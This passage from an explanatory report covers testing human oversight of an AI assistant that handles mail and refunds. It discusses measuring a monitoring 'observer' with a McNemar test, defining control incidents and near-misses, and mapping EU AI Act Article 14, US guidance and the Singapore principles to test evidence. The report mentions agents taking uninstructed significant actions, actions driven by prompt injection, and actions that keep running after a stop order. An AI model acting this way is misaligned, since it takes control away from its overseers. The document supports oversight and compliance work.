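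A repeat test can be quite sensitive if it uses the same actions. Instead of comparing two miss rates, the owner counts only the actions on which the old and new verdicts differ. If the change made no real difference, each of those is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration. The chance that six changed verdicts all go in the same direction is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3\%,$$

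so six new misses and no new catches would be good evidence that an update had made the observer worse. This is the idea behind the exact McNemar test, which Yang and colleagues used for their comparisons. Since verdicts vary anyway, the owner should replay the six before blaming the update.

The labelled set should also include real events. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They count only significant actions that nobody instructed as control incidents, and they treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. The firm therefore needs a broader log that covers actions caused by prompt injection.

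### What the law and official guidance expect

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most specific legal text on human oversight, but it applies only to high-risk systems. DLA Piper lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services among the high-risk areas. An assistant that answers mail and issues small refunds probably falls outside these areas, but its owner should check again before letting it sort job applications.

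The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

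In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product legislation, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. If a type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units can stay exempt until its design changes significantly.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways to check compliance with these requirements. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. An empirical test measures whether overseers notice errors and step in, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace. They suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards, almost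 any arrangement could count as compliant and the uncertainty may be hardest on small businesses.

The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to test because a person can know about the bias and still approve a bad request. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that awareness will be hard to enforce. Planted bad requests would give an auditor better evidence than a training certificate, but Article 14 doesn't state how many a reviewer must catch.

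The American guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST (2026) has published a draft classification of attacks on agents and defenses against them, with comments open until December 18. It also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on agent identity and authorization in October. Responsibility is less settled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work.

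International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 went further on agents. The ten principles that followed, which have no legal force, call for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They allow fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable, but also call for renewing deployment approval while the agent operates.

The firm's test would produce evidence for many of these expectations, but some have no clear pass mark:

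| Expectation | Evidence from the test | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the system safely (Article 14) | Actions that ran after the stop order, and whether an employee could finish the task | What counts as a safe state |
| People can override or reverse its output (Article 14) | Test actions that an employee refused | What to do about effects that nobody can reverse |
| Overseers remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Share of planted requests that the reviewer catches | Any required catch rate |
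| Controls work before deployment (US guidance) | Route trials, replay and rehearsals | Acceptable miss rates, and a common scale for the severity of incidents |
| People decide at defined points (Singapore principles) | Written rules, and trials showing that held actions reach a person | How much reliability justifies fewer approvals |
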